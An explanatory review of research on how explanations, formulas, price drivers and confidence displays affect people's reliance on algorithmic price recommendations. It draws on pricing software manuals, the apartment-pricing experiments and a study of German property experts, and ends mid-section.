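# Explanations and confidence displays: their effect on reliance on algorithmic recommendations, with pricing as the test case

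## What overrides are for and how reliance is measured

Many companies now use software to propose prices. The software estimates from past sales how demand responds to price, looks for the price that best serves a goal, such as a higher margin or an empty shelf by the end of the season, and shows it to an employee, who can accept it or choose another. Demand forecasts and medical diagnoses reach people in much the same way. The software's proposal is a *recommendation*, and a decision that departs from it is an *override*. The screen may also show an explanation, which gives reasons for the recommendation or similar past cases, or a *confidence display*, which is a probability, range or label that expresses the uncertainty in the model's output.

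Vendors offer explanations and confidence displays as a help to staff. They can help a person notice which recommendations are wrong, but they can also make every recommendation more convincing, including the wrong ones. If acceptance rises from 80% to 90% after a company adds explanations, the company can't tell from that increase alone which effect occurred, and the second may be costing it money.

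### An analyst and a recommended price

Oracle's *Manage Recommendations*, a chapter in the manual for the company's retail pricing software, describes the analyst's job. The analyst sees a table of items, each with a proposed markdown, promotion or regular price change, and can accept the price, reject it (the item then stays at its current ticket price) or choose a different one. Oracle uses "override" only for choosing a different price, but a rejection also departs from the recommendation, and researchers would count both.

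An analyst's new price has to be on a price ladder, a fixed list of permitted prices or discounts. In Oracle's example, an analyst asks for 22% off an item that originally cost 159.99, which comes to 124.79. The nearest permitted prices are 119.99 and 127.99, so the override fails if the tolerance is zero and rounds to one of those two prices if the tolerance is 3%. The analyst then presses Recalculate, and the software projects sales and margin at the new price. Reviewed items go to a buyer for approval, while recommendations that meet preset criteria can go out with the status "Auto Approved".

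For each item, the screen also offers a written explanation from a generative AI model. It covers the item's recent sales and stock, the recommended price and markdown, and the business rules behind the result, such as a target for how much stock to sell before the item leaves the shop. It also gives projected sales, revenue, margin and stock at both the recommended and the current price, but not the probability that the forecast is right. These projections come from the same pricing model that recommended the price. Because that model has already chosen the price with the best projection its rules allow, an override should normally look worse after Recalculate, whether or not the analyst has a good reason for it.

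Whether an analyst can have a good reason to override the model depends on what kind of mistakes the model makes. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) separates random errors, which follow no pattern that a person could spot, from systematic errors, which follow one. If all the errors are random, case-by-case judgement is useless, and the best policy is to follow whichever does better on average, the person or the model. A person can catch only systematic errors. In pricing, these often arise from *private information*, something relevant that the analyst has and the model lacks. For example, if a rival shop closed on Monday and the model's sales data ends on Sunday, an analyst who walked past the shop can raise a price that the model has set too low.

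An override makes money when the recommendation is wrong and the analyst can tell that it is, and loses money when the recommendation is right. The override rate alone therefore doesn't show whether an analyst who overrides often is adding a good deal of value or destroying it.

### What a display can put in front of the analyst

The most complete display is the model's formula, for instance a fixed number of dollars per square metre plus a fixed amount per bathroom. Experiments on apartment prices have displayed such formulas on screen. Displaying the formula only works for models simple enough to write in a line or two.

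For more complicated models, vendors usually show *drivers*, the inputs that moved a recommendation up or down, with the size of each effect. Researchers call this feature attribution. Pricefx's *Price Guidance Accelerator*, which uses past transactions to recommend prices, discounts or margins to sales teams, shows how much each attribute contributed to a prediction. PriceLabs, which prices holiday rentals, shows a base price and adjustments for season and local demand when the owner hovers over a date. A driver list can expose a wrong recommendation if an input is out of date or a relevant factor is missing. But an analyst who does not look for gaps may see only that the effects add up to the recommended price.

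*Comparables* are similar past cases with known outcomes, such as recent sales of similar flats. The closest equivalent in pricing software is a set of competing offers. PriceLabs' *How to set up your base price?* describes a map that the owner can open before accepting the recommended base price. It shows the listings that the software treats as competitors, with the average price and number of bedrooms of each. PriceLabs recommends the map only for market experts. Unlike a list of drivers, comparables let the analyst check a recommendation against something outside the model's arithmetic, though the software still chooses which cases count as similar.

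A confidence display directs attention, so that an analyst with four hundred items to review in one afternoon looks hardest at the least certain ones. It gives no reasons. Written reasons like Oracle's can put any of this material into sentences, but they also add a risk, because the prose can be just as fluent when the price is poor.

### Reliance is what people do

*Reliance* means whether people accept, adjust or reject recommendations. Trust is an attitude, which people usually report in questionnaires. Schemmer and colleagues point out that the two can differ, since a customer may distrust a bank's adviser and still conclude that following the advice is the best option available. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured reliance objectively. Most also collected ratings of trust, confidence or usefulness, but the review concludes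 that such ratings do not show whether people rely on recommendations in the right cases.

Accepting a wrong recommendation is *overreliance*, and rejecting a right one is *underreliance*. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. These terms apply to single decisions, and two others describe an analyst's behavior across many decisions. *Discrimination* is how well a person tells right recommendations from wrong ones (here the word does not mean unequal treatment of people). The *acceptance threshold* is how readily the person accepts any recommendation, right or wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a closely related distinction between the loss from following recommendations too often or too seldom and the loss from failing to tell cases apart.

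Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as spotting a faint tone in noise, puts a number on each idea. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to advice. Suppose each recommendation makes some impression of soundness on the analyst. Right recommendations make a stronger impression on average than wrong ones, but the two spreads overlap, and the analyst accepts whatever falls above some cut-off. Call the share of right recommendations that the analyst accepts the hit rate, HR, and the share of wrong ones that the analyst accepts the false alarm rate, FAR. Then

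sensitivity: d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

threshold: c = −½ [z(HR) + z(FAR)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity is the distance between the two spreads, in standard deviations. At d′ = 0 the analyst accepts right and wrong prices at the same rate and might as well flip a coin. A negative c means a readiness to accept, and a positive c means reluctance. The formulas assume that the two spreads are equally wide.

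### One hundred recommendations

Suppose an analyst reviews 100 recommended prices, of which 80 are right, meaning close enough to the best price that changing them would not be worthwhile. Without any display, the analyst accepts 70 of the 80 right prices and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. With display A, which explains the recommendations, the analyst accepts 76 right prices and 14 wrong ones. With display B, the analyst accepts the same 76 right prices but only 6 wrong ones. Each wrong price accepted costs $500, each right price rejected costs $100, and catching a wrong price costs nothing.

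| | Right prices accepted (of 80) | Wrong prices accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions | Sensitivity d′ | Threshold c | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 70 | 10 | 80 | 1.15 | −0.58 | $6,000 |
| Display A | 76 | 14 | 82 | 1.12 | −1.08 | $7,400 |
| Display B | 76 | 6 | 90 | 2.17 | −0.56 | $3,400 |

Display A raises the number of correct decisions from 80 to 82, but the analyst's sensitivity barely changes and, if anything, falls. The main change is in the threshold. The analyst now accepts more recommendations, both good and bad, catches 6 errors instead of 10, and loses the company another $1,400. Display B barely changes the threshold and improves the analyst's ability to tell good prices from bad.

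Accuracy is also misleading in the first row. Someone who accepted all 100 recommendations unread would also make 80 correct decisions, so the analyst adds no accuracy. But the analyst saves $4,000 compared with accepting everything, which would let 20 wrong prices through at a cost of $10,000.

The costs also determine how cautious an analyst ought to be. Under the equal-width assumption, the loss is lowest at

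c = (1/d′) × ln[(number wrong × cost of accepting one) ÷ (number right × cost of rejecting one)]

which for the analyst without a display is ln(10,000 ÷ 8,000) ÷ 1.15, or about 0.19. At that threshold, and with no gain in discrimination, the analyst would accept about 52 of the right prices and 4 or 5 of the wrong ones. Only 67 decisions in 100 would be correct, yet the loss would fall to roughly $5,000. Had the two mistakes cost the same, the best threshold would lie well on the accepting side, and display A would have saved money. It follows that a rise in acceptance is neither good nor bad until someone has priced the errors.

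### What a confidence figure has to get right

The same costs determine how the analyst should use a stated probability. If a price has a chance *p* of being right, accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × $500, and rejecting it has an expected cost of *p* × $100. The two are equal at *p* = 5/6, about 83%, so the analyst should accept the price when the probability is above that figure and reject it when the probability is below.

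The rule depends on *calibration*, meaning that outputs labeled 80% confident are right 80% of the time. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to each of a hundred prices. If 90 are right, accepting them all costs $5,000 and rejecting them all costs $9,000. If only 70 are right, accepting them all costs $15,000 and rejecting them all costs $7,000, so an analyst who follows the label makes the more expensive choice.

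Calibration is not enough, though. A model that labels every price 80%, and is right on 80% of them, has perfect calibration and offers no help in choosing which ones to check. A useful confidence figure also has to vary, and to be lower on the prices that are actually wrong. (Psychologists also speak of "calibrated trust", by which they mean a person's trust matching a system's ability. That is a property of the person, whereas calibration in the sense above belongs to the model.)

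### Measuring how far a person moves

Prices are numbers, and an analyst can go part of the way towards a recommendation, which a count of acceptances misses. For this case researchers on advice-taking use the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final figure − first figure) ÷ (recommendation − first figure)

If an analyst would have charged $40, sees a recommendation of $50 and settles on $43, the analyst has given the recommendation a weight of 0.3, which is the $3 change divided by the $10 gap. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the recommendation, 0.5 means they split the difference, and 1 means they adopted it. The weight is undefined when the first figure equals the recommendation, because the gap is zero, and it is unstable when the two are close.

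Reliance should be judged by the difference between the weight a person gives good recommendations and the weight they give bad ones, just as sensitivity depends on the difference between hits and false alarms. A high average weight isn't enough, because a person who gives every recommendation a weight of 0.7 gives the bad ones as much weight as the good ones. Researchers on demand forecasting call this habit naive advice weighting.

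Calculating the weight of advice requires the person's own figure from before they see the recommendation. The measure that Schemmer and colleagues propose for yes-or-no decisions also requires a first answer, because accepting a recommendation doesn't by itself show that it had any influence. An analyst who accepts a correct price among the hundred above may have been about to set that price anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also points out that reliance cannot be inferred when the first answer and the advice agree. Schemmer and colleagues therefore calculate two ratios, using only cases where the first answer and the advice disagree.

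Among cases where the person was wrong at first and the recommendation was right, *relative AI reliance* (RAIR) is the share in which the person switched to the right answer.

Among cases where the person was right at first and the recommendation was wrong, *relative self-reliance* (RSR) is the share in which the person kept the right answer.

RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1, and a person who scored 1 on both would discriminate perfectly between correct and incorrect advice. RAIR is a hit rate and 1 − RSR is a false alarm rate, both calculated without the cases where the person and the algorithm agreed, so the signal detection formulas apply to them. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 10 used RAIR and 9 used RSR. Plain accuracy was the most common measure, used in 16.

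### Two hundred people and a set of hotel reviews

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measure on 200 people from an online recruitment site and kept 199 of them. Each participant read 16 hotel reviews and judged whether each was genuine or a fake written for pay. After judging a review, participants saw a model's verdict and could change their answer. One group saw only the verdict. The other also saw the review with the most influential words highlighted, a driver display for text. The model was right 86% of the time overall, but the researchers chose the 16 reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. Participants did not know the model's accuracy.

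Highlighting raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9% (*p* = 0.05). RSR fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, but the change was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.54). Schemmer and colleagues conclude that explanations reduced underreliance without simply making people more compliant, which would have lowered RSR significantly.

In the group without highlighting, people adopted 30% of the right verdicts they had disagreed with and 28% of the wrong ones, which by the formulas above is a sensitivity of about 0.04. This looks like people sticking to their first answer whatever the advice, although the researchers take the group's RSR of 72% as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. Highlighting raised sensitivity to about 0.23 and lowered the threshold from 0.56 to 0.40, so people told right advice from wrong a little better and accepted advice a little more readily. This is better than display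 A but far short of display B. It also rests on a borderline *p*-value and on a task at which people do little better than chance, with a model that was wrong half the time.

Trust ratings were nearly the same in both groups. Participants with higher trust tended to have a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, meaning they accepted more of the advice, both correct and incorrect. Schemmer and colleagues also attribute part of the effect to a gain in self-confidence, but the averages in their table show a larger gain in the group without explanations, so the evidence for that claim is weak.

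### When the pair beats both

*Complementary performance* means that a person with a model does better than either would alone. Schemmer and colleagues use it to test whether a given pair of RAIR and RSR values is appropriate. Their participants did not achieve it. Accuracy after advice was 56.3% with highlighting and 53.9% without, not significantly different from their unaided accuracy.

The two ratios show what success would take. Let IA be the number of cases in which the person is right at first and the advice wrong, and CA the number in which the person is wrong and the advice right. Compared with the model alone, the person rescues RSR × IA cases and spoils (1 − RAIR) × CA. The pair beats the model only if

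RSR × IA > (1 − RAIR) × CA

and, by the same reasoning, it beats the person alone only if RAIR × CA > (1 − RSR) × IA. Both conditions assume that people leave their answer alone when the model agrees with it. The better the model is relative to the person, the larger CA grows against IA, and the harder it becomes for overrides to pay for themselves.

Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets, with more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people on tasks from skin cancer to fake news headlines. In four of the datasets, different people had worked with and without advice, so the researchers had to infer who would have changed their minds. Where person and model disagreed, people adopted right advice 34% of the time and rejected wrong advice 80% of the time. Right advice that contradicted the person made up 21% of all cases and wrong advice 13%. In every 100 cases, then, people overrode the model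 correctly about 10 times and incorrectly about 14 times. They did better with advice than without it and, on these averages, worse than the model alone, though they beat it in some datasets. Four of the datasets included a total of 16 versions with explanations. Berger and colleagues thought explanations might increase sensitivity and acceptance, but found no clear pattern in either.

None of these people were setting prices, and in 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review the participants were novices. A retailer could not easily compute the same measures from its own records. An Oracle-style log holds the recommendation and the final decision, but not the price the analyst had in mind beforehand. The retailer could ask for that price first, but people who commit to an answer tend to stick to it, and Schemmer and colleagues suspect this kept their RAIR low. The retailer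 would also need to know which recommendations were right, and it only sees sales at the price it charged. Researchers avoid this problem by choosing tasks with known answers, and one of the most convenient is estimating the price of an apartment that has already sold.

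## Apartment prices with the model's formula on display

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), then at Microsoft Research, asked 3,800 people to estimate apartment prices across four experiments. They wanted to know whether people use a price model better when they can see its formula. They publicly registered their hypotheses before each experiment, so they could not change them to fit the results.

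### The same prices on four screens

The researchers took sales from 2013 to 2015 on the Upper West Side of New York and fitted a linear regression. A model of this kind multiplies each input by a fixed number, its coefficient, and adds up the results. With the coefficients rounded to make them readable, the formula was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The first model explains 82% of the variation in sale prices. A second model kept the numbers in the first model's formula and added coefficients for six more inputs: bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. The extra inputs barely changed the accuracy. For the ordinary apartments in the experiments, the researchers used only cases where the two models gave the same price to the nearest $100,000, and they displayed that rounded price.

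The first experiment recruited 1,250 paid online workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Four groups worked with a model that used either two or eight inputs and either displayed or hid its coefficients. A fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the model gave all four groups the same price for each ordinary apartment, so any difference between those groups came from the presentation. This comparison is rarely possible with commercial software, because simplifying a model to make it explainable usually changes its recommendations too.

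Participants practised on ten apartments, learning the actual sale price after each one. They then priced twelve new apartments without feedback. For each, they guessed what price the model would give, saw the model's price, and then estimated the actual sale price. The researchers put two apartments with odd layouts last because people trust a model less once they have seen it make a mistake.

### Ordinary apartments

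The table gives average results, in thousands of dollars, for the ten ordinary apartments, which sold for about $1.2 million on average. The last row is the average of the errors the researchers list for each apartment.

| | Error in guessing the model's price | Distance of own estimate from the model's price | Distance of own estimate from the sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, formula visible | 132 | 155 | 233 |
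| Eight inputs, formula visible | 261 | 164 | 248 |
| Two inputs, formula hidden | 206 | 144 | 232 |
| Eight inputs, formula hidden | 239 | 151 | 234 |
| No model | – | – | 331 |
| Model alone | – | – | about 180 |

The first column shows whether people understood the model well enough to predict its output, which the researchers call simulation. People who saw the short formula did much better than the rest, and people who saw the long one did worse than those who saw no formula. Eight multiplications are a lot to do by eye, and one coefficient looked wrong because it subtracted money for each additional room, to offset what the model had already added for bedrooms and bathrooms. Some less technical participants in *Comparables XAI* (2026) also struggled to understand linear factors.

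A recent experiment on other algorithms also suggests that only some explanations make a model predictable. Popowski et al. (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, argue that people can predict an algorithm if the idea behind it comes readily to mind, is compact and matches their own understanding of it. Participants were 85% accurate in predicting algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% accurate for those that did not. None of the conditions produced a significant gain by itself.

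Being able to predict the apartment model did not lead people to follow it more closely. The researchers had expected people who saw the short formula to stay closer to the model's price than people with the long hidden one. The two groups' estimates were $155,000 and $151,000 away from it, respectively, a difference that was not significant (*p* = 0.5). The first group rated their confidence in the model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale. In the second experiment, the difference in confidence was not significant.

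All four groups would have done better to copy the model. Having a model cut the average error from $331,000 to between $232,000 and $248,000, but entering the model's own price every time would have cut it to about $180,000. People moved about $150,000 away from the model on a typical apartment, which made their estimates worse on average. Participants with the two-input model knew six facts that it ignored, but these gave them little reason to override it on ordinary apartments, because the eight-input model was almost equally accurate. Showing or hiding the formula made little difference to these results. The largest gap in error between the four groups was $16,000, or roughly 1% of the average price.

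### Two apartments with too many bathrooms

Anyone reading the formula can see that it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however small the apartment. This works for ordinary apartments, because those with more bathrooms also tend to be better in other ways, but it fails when someone squeezes an extra bathroom into a small home. The researchers used this weakness to pick two apartments on which the model would be badly wrong.

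Apartment 11 was real, with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. It sold for $649,000. The two-input model priced it at $1.19 million and the eight-input model at $1.10 million. Apartment 12 was invented, because no real apartment in the data had the same large error under both models. It had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, and its price worked out as

3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

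which appeared on the screen as $1.5 million. With a single bathroom the same apartment would come to $816,000, so the two extra bathrooms account for $700,000 of the price.

On apartment 12, people who could see a formula stayed closer to the model's $1.5 million than those who could not (*p* = 0.003). Average estimates in the four groups ranged from $1.25 million to $1.48 million. The researchers had expected people who could see the bathroom coefficient to be better at spotting the mistake. They did not register that expectation because they thought understanding how the model reached a price might instead make a person more inclined to accept it.

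On apartment 11, the four groups did not differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the model's price (*p* = 0.38), but people with a visible formula gave estimates clearly further from the sale price (*p* < 0.001). The two measures would have agreed if every estimate had fallen between the sale price and the model's price, since any dollar further from one is a dollar closer to the other. Some people must therefore have gone outside that range, for instance by estimating more than the model did, which counts as a departure from the model but is even further from the sale price. Distance from the sale price is the better measure of whether a person corrected the model's error, and by that measure the visible formula did harm on apartment 11. Apartment 12 has no sale price, so only distance from the model is available, but the model's price there was almost certainly far too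 high.

The benefit of having a model also reversed on apartment 11. People with a model priced it more accurately than the model did, but less accurately than people who had never seen one. The researchers suspect that participants anchored on the model's price, starting from it and adjusting too little.

In signal detection terms, the first experiment looks like a loss of discrimination. The longer version of the paper, by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), compares the combined groups that saw a formula with the groups that did not. On ordinary apartments, where departing from the model did harm, people who saw a formula ended up slightly further from it (*p* = 0.016). On apartment 12, where departing would have helped, they ended up closer to it. A simple shift towards acceptance would have moved both results in the same direction. The effect on ordinary apartments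 is small, however, and it was no longer significant in the second experiment (*p* = 0.07).

That second experiment tested whether people had missed the error because Upper West Side prices seem absurd to most Americans anyway. The researchers divided the prices, the maintenance fees and nearly all the coefficients by ten, so that the average apartment cost $120,000, and recruited 750 new people. This time they registered the prediction that a visible formula would make people worse at correcting the model. The prediction held for apartment 12 (*p* < 0.001). The results for apartment 11 followed the same pattern as before, with no significant difference in distance from the model (*p* = 0.07) but a larger error against the sale price when the formula was visible (*p* = 0.008).

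### Estimating before seeing the model

The third experiment changed the order by having its 1,000 participants estimate the prices of all twelve apartments before they heard that there was a model. They then saw each apartment again, with their first estimate and the model's price, and could revise. The researchers could then calculate the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the model's price that a person moves.

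On the unusual apartments, the harm from showing the formula disappeared. People who could see it did not differ significantly from people who could not in how far they moved from the model's price, for either apartment 11 (*p* = 0.34) or apartment 12 (*p* = 0.85). On the ordinary apartments, the registered comparison again found no significant difference between the weight people gave the short visible formula (0.64) and the long hidden one (0.60). The combined test in the longer version did find a difference, with weights of 0.64 for each of the two visible models against 0.55 and 0.60 for the hidden ones (*p* = 0.001). In this experiment, showing the formula made people follow the model more where it was the better guide, without making them follow it more where it was wrong. For a fifth group, labeling the long hidden formula "Human Expert" instead of "Model" made no significant difference.

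This is encouraging for anyone who wants to ask analysts for their own price first, but the experiment does not prove that asking first was the cause. Nobody in the third experiment saw the model without estimating first, so the improvement rests on a comparison with two earlier experiments that also differed in other ways. The earlier participants had practised on ten apartments instead of three, and they had guessed the model's price before giving their own. (Researchers have also tested designs that force people to think first in tasks other than pricing.)

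In a pilot study, participants priced one apartment at a time. They gave a first estimate, saw the model's price and formula, revised their estimate, and went on to the next apartment. People with the short visible formula soon gave first estimates that were closer to the model's price than other people's were, although they had not yet seen that price (*p* < 0.001). The researchers think they had learned the coefficients and were applying them in their heads. That can be useful, since the formula beats most people's judgement on ordinary apartments, but the first estimate is no longer independent. An analyst who works through four hundred items with a simple formula on display may, from about the tenth item on, enter the formula's price under "your own price", along with any mistakes in the formula. The researchers later avoided this by collecting all first estimates before introducing the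 model.

### Pointing out the unusual apartment

In the fourth experiment, the researchers tested a warning. They recruited 800 people, used only the two-input model and dropped the step in which people guessed the model's price. Half the participants saw the formula and half did not. Within each half, some also saw a message in red above the unusual apartments about their odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, with a request to take it into account.

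One of the unusual apartments was apartment 12 from the earlier experiments. The other, also invented, had three bathrooms in 350 square feet, and the model priced it at $1.14 million. The table shows the average estimates.

| | 726 square feet (model's price: $1.5 million) | 350 square feet (model's price: $1.1 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Formula visible, no warning | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
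| Formula hidden, no warning | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Formula visible, warning | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Formula hidden, warning | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

Without the warning, people who could see the formula estimated $110,000 more for each apartment than people who could not (*p* < 0.001 for both), repeating the harm found in the first two experiments. With the warning, the gap disappeared for the larger apartment and shrank to a statistically insignificant $50,000 for the smaller one (*p* = 0.10).

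The warning helped both groups, but it helped the people who saw the formula more. It lowered their estimates for the two odd apartments by $160,000 and $140,000, compared with $50,000 and $80,000 for the others. The corrected estimates are probably still too high. Neither apartment has a true price, but two real apartments of similar size give some idea of what the larger one might sell for. Apartment 11, with two bathrooms, sold for $649,000. A one-bathroom apartment of 788 square feet, which the researchers placed between the two odd ones, sold for $1.17 million. The average estimate for the larger odd apartment, $1.27 million, is higher than both.

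The warning was more accurate than any a retailer could install, because the researchers knew which apartments the model had overpriced and put the message only on those. A real system would have to identify unusual items itself, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to do it. That model would sometimes flag an item whose price is right and miss one whose price is wrong. The experiment did not test how people react to a false warning, or whether they stop checking items that carry none.

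### Overload or anchoring

The researchers attribute the harm to information overload. A screen full of numbers, they argue, draws attention away from the apartment itself, so people fail to notice that it has three bathrooms but only one bedroom. They distinguish this from working memory load, which is the effort of holding many things in mind at once. More recently, *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI* (2026) proposes a theory that explanations can make decisions worse by adding to cognitive load.

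Anchoring could also explain the results of the first two experiments. When participants gave their final estimate, their guess of the model's price was still on the screen. People with the short formula could work out that the model would price apartment 12 at about $1.5 million, so their anchor was high. People without a formula apparently assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed too low, which gave them a lower and better starting point. The third experiment does not show which explanation is right, because estimating first both let people look at each apartment without distraction and replaced their guess about the model with an anchor of their own.

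In the fourth experiment, no one guessed the model's price, but the gap between the visible-formula and hidden-formula groups remained. Anchoring on those guesses may have added to the effect in the first two experiments, but it can't fully explain it. Participants probably also anchored on the model's actual price, but that price was the same for everyone, so it can't explain a difference between groups.

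That leaves overload as the best supported account, though not a proven one. If it is right, eight coefficients should distract people more than two, and the evidence for that is mixed. On ordinary apartments, the long visible formula did give the worst results on every measure, but the researchers noticed this only when they went back to the data, and people may instead have distrusted the negative coefficient for rooms. On apartment 12, where overload is supposed to cause harm, the number of inputs had no clear effect in the first experiment (*p* = 0.29).

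A second difficulty is that the formula might have persuaded people that the high price was justified. Someone who sees three bathrooms priced at $350,000 each may notice the odd layout and still conclude that the model has accounted for it. The warning would counter that too, because it both pointed out the layout and told people to take it into account. The researchers did not track where people looked or ask them to think aloud, and they acknowledge that they can't tell whether participants understood why the model was wrong. A direct test of overload could show people equally many irrelevant numbers, with the formula hidden, and check whether they miss the same errors.

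Hiding the formula until someone asks for it, as the researchers suggest, should remove most of the harm if the cause is clutter. If the cause is the formula's persuasiveness, the harm will return as soon as the analyst opens the panel.

### Later experiments and the limits of these

Recent studies have more often tested other tasks than repeated the apartment experiments. The closest is *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), in which 180 people forecast demand for rental bikes using a model that was either transparent or a black box. Some could adjust its forecasts within a limit and others could not. Average error was lower with the transparent model, both without adjustment (122 against 137) and with it (106 against 113), but the differences were not statistically significant. This is consistent with the results for ordinary apartments, where showing the formula changed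 accuracy very little.

*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), by contrast, reports a benefit from showing how a model works. Among participants who could adjust a statistical forecast, those who saw how the model had built it made the smallest adjustments and had the lowest error. This advantage disappeared among participants who could also change the model's components. Participants who received no explanation of the model rated their own understanding highest. The gain came from leaving a good forecast alone. Participants in the apartment study would also have done better by adjusting less, since their final predictions were worse than the model's by about $50,000 an apartment. The exception was apartment 12, where they adjusted too little.

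There is therefore fairly strong evidence that people are less likely to notice a model's errors when they can see its formula, but the effect is untested outside a narrow setting. It appeared in three of the four experiments, and the researchers had predicted it in the second. But the evidence comes from three apartments, two of them invented, and a single linear model that priced all three too high, so the experiments don't show whether people would also miss a price that was too low. The sessions were short, and participants earned the same flat fee regardless of accuracy, which gave them little reason to study an odd layout. An analyst responsible for a product line's margin has more reason to look closely.

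The visible formula helped the researchers, though not the participants, find the model's weak point. They looked at the $350,000 coefficient on bathrooms and asked what would happen if they added bathrooms and changed nothing else. This would have been much harder with a black box. A company could likewise have someone use a visible formula to search for the conditions under which the model fails, and turn them into warnings before analysts see any prices.

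The participants were also laypeople, most of whom had presumably never valued an apartment in Manhattan. Even without a warning, a professional valuer might doubt that a 726-square-foot apartment has three bathrooms. Other experiments have shown price drivers to property professionals.

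## Price drivers shown to property professionals

Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, asked 153 people from the German property industry, with an average of 13.8 years' experience, to estimate the listing prices of apartments. Some of them also saw a model's prediction and its drivers. The model was a random forest, which averages the output of many decision trees, so the researchers could not write it out in one line as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did with theirs. The drivers of a model like this have to be calculated separately, most commonly with SHAP or LIME.

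### Dividing a price among its inputs

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) shows how much each input contributes to the gap between the model's price for one flat and its average price for all flats. It calculates these contributions with a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players.

Suppose a model prices flats using only the city and whether there is a balcony. Its average prediction is €400,000, and it predicts €480,000 for a Frankfurt flat with a balcony. To divide the €80,000 difference between the two inputs, SHAP uses the model's average prediction when only one of them is fixed at this flat's value.

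| Inputs fixed | Model's average price |
|---|---|
| None | €400,000 |
| City only | €450,000 |
| Balcony only | €410,000 |
| Both | €480,000 |

If the city comes first, the balcony adds €30,000. If the balcony comes first, it adds €10,000. SHAP averages the two, so the balcony gets +€20,000 and the city, by the same method, gets +€60,000. In general,

driver of input *i* = average over all orders of [v(S and *i*) − v(S)]

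where S is the set of inputs that come before *i*, and v is the model's average price with those inputs fixed. The drivers always add up to the gap. Ten inputs have more than 3.6 million orders, so software uses shortcuts.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) creates slightly altered versions of the flat and runs the model on each. It fits a linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the versions closest to the real flat. The coefficients of that formula are the drivers. The two methods can produce slightly different drivers for the same flat, but users read them in much the same way.

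### The model's reasons and the market's

Drivers describe how a model reached its output, but people easily mistake them for a description of the market. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022) points out that a SHAP value shrinks when the model also includes a closely related input. If the model above had a second input that exactly duplicated the balcony, such as "outdoor space", the balcony's driver would fall from +€20,000 to about +€8,300, even though the flat and its predicted price would be the same. The starting point is also hard to interpret, because the average prediction may not match any real flat.

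The German experiment included the district's share of Green Party voters as an input. The model gives it weight because districts with many Green voters tend to be expensive, but persuading neighbours to vote Green would not raise a flat's value. A driver also doesn't show what would happen if an input changed. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), four participants thought a driver's sign and size showed which way to change the input, which the display did not support. A pricing analyst who sees that a 30% markdown takes €2 off the expected margin per item cannot tell from this whether 20% or 40% would be better.

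People also read driver lists in different ways. *CoAX* (2026) studied how 20 students used scores for the importance of each input. Some focused on the largest scores, others added the scores up, and some learned patterns in the scores while ignoring the inputs' values, which is a mistake because an input's importance depends on its value.

### What the experts believed before and after

Bauer and colleagues tested whether seeing price drivers changes what experts believe about prices. They described each apartment by ten characteristics and varied only three: the city (Frankfurt or Cologne), the balcony and the Green vote. The experiment had four stages, and the experts received no feedback on their accuracy in any of them.

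In the first stage, the experts priced four apartments per square metre. They started from the average of €9,600, used sliders to add or subtract up to €2,500 for each of the three characteristics, and rated their confidence. In the second stage, they priced eight other apartments with no aid, with the model's prediction, or with the prediction and its SHAP values in euros. The third stage repeated the first without any aid. In the last stage, they priced a single apartment in Chemnitz, a mid-sized city in eastern Germany.

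Between the first and third stages, experts who had seen drivers changed their slider values by €299 on average, compared with €165 for those who had seen only predictions and €166 for those with no aid. The €166 change reflects noise, since people rarely enter exactly the same number twice. Seeing only a prediction therefore changed beliefs no more than having no aid.

To find out whether beliefs had moved towards the drivers, the researchers treated each later belief as a mixture:

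later belief = a × earlier belief + (1 − a) × driver

Their regression estimates the two weights separately for each group:

later = β₁ × earlier + β₂ × (P × earlier) + β₃ × (D × earlier) + β₄ × driver + β₅ × (P × driver) + β₆ × (D × driver) + controls

*Driver* is the average SHAP value for that characteristic, whether or not the expert saw it. P is 1 for experts who saw a prediction, and D is 1 for those who also saw drivers. The controls account for differences between experts and between apartments. Adding the coefficients gives the weights below.

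| | Weight on earlier belief | Weight on the model's driver |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Prediction only | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| Prediction and drivers | 0.52 | 0.37 |

Experts who saw the model's price drivers shifted about 25 percentage points of weight from their own beliefs to the model's (β₃ = −0.24, β₆ = 0.25, both *p* < 0.01). On these estimates, an expert who thought a balcony added €200 per square metre would move about €100 closer to the model after seeing a driver of +€600.

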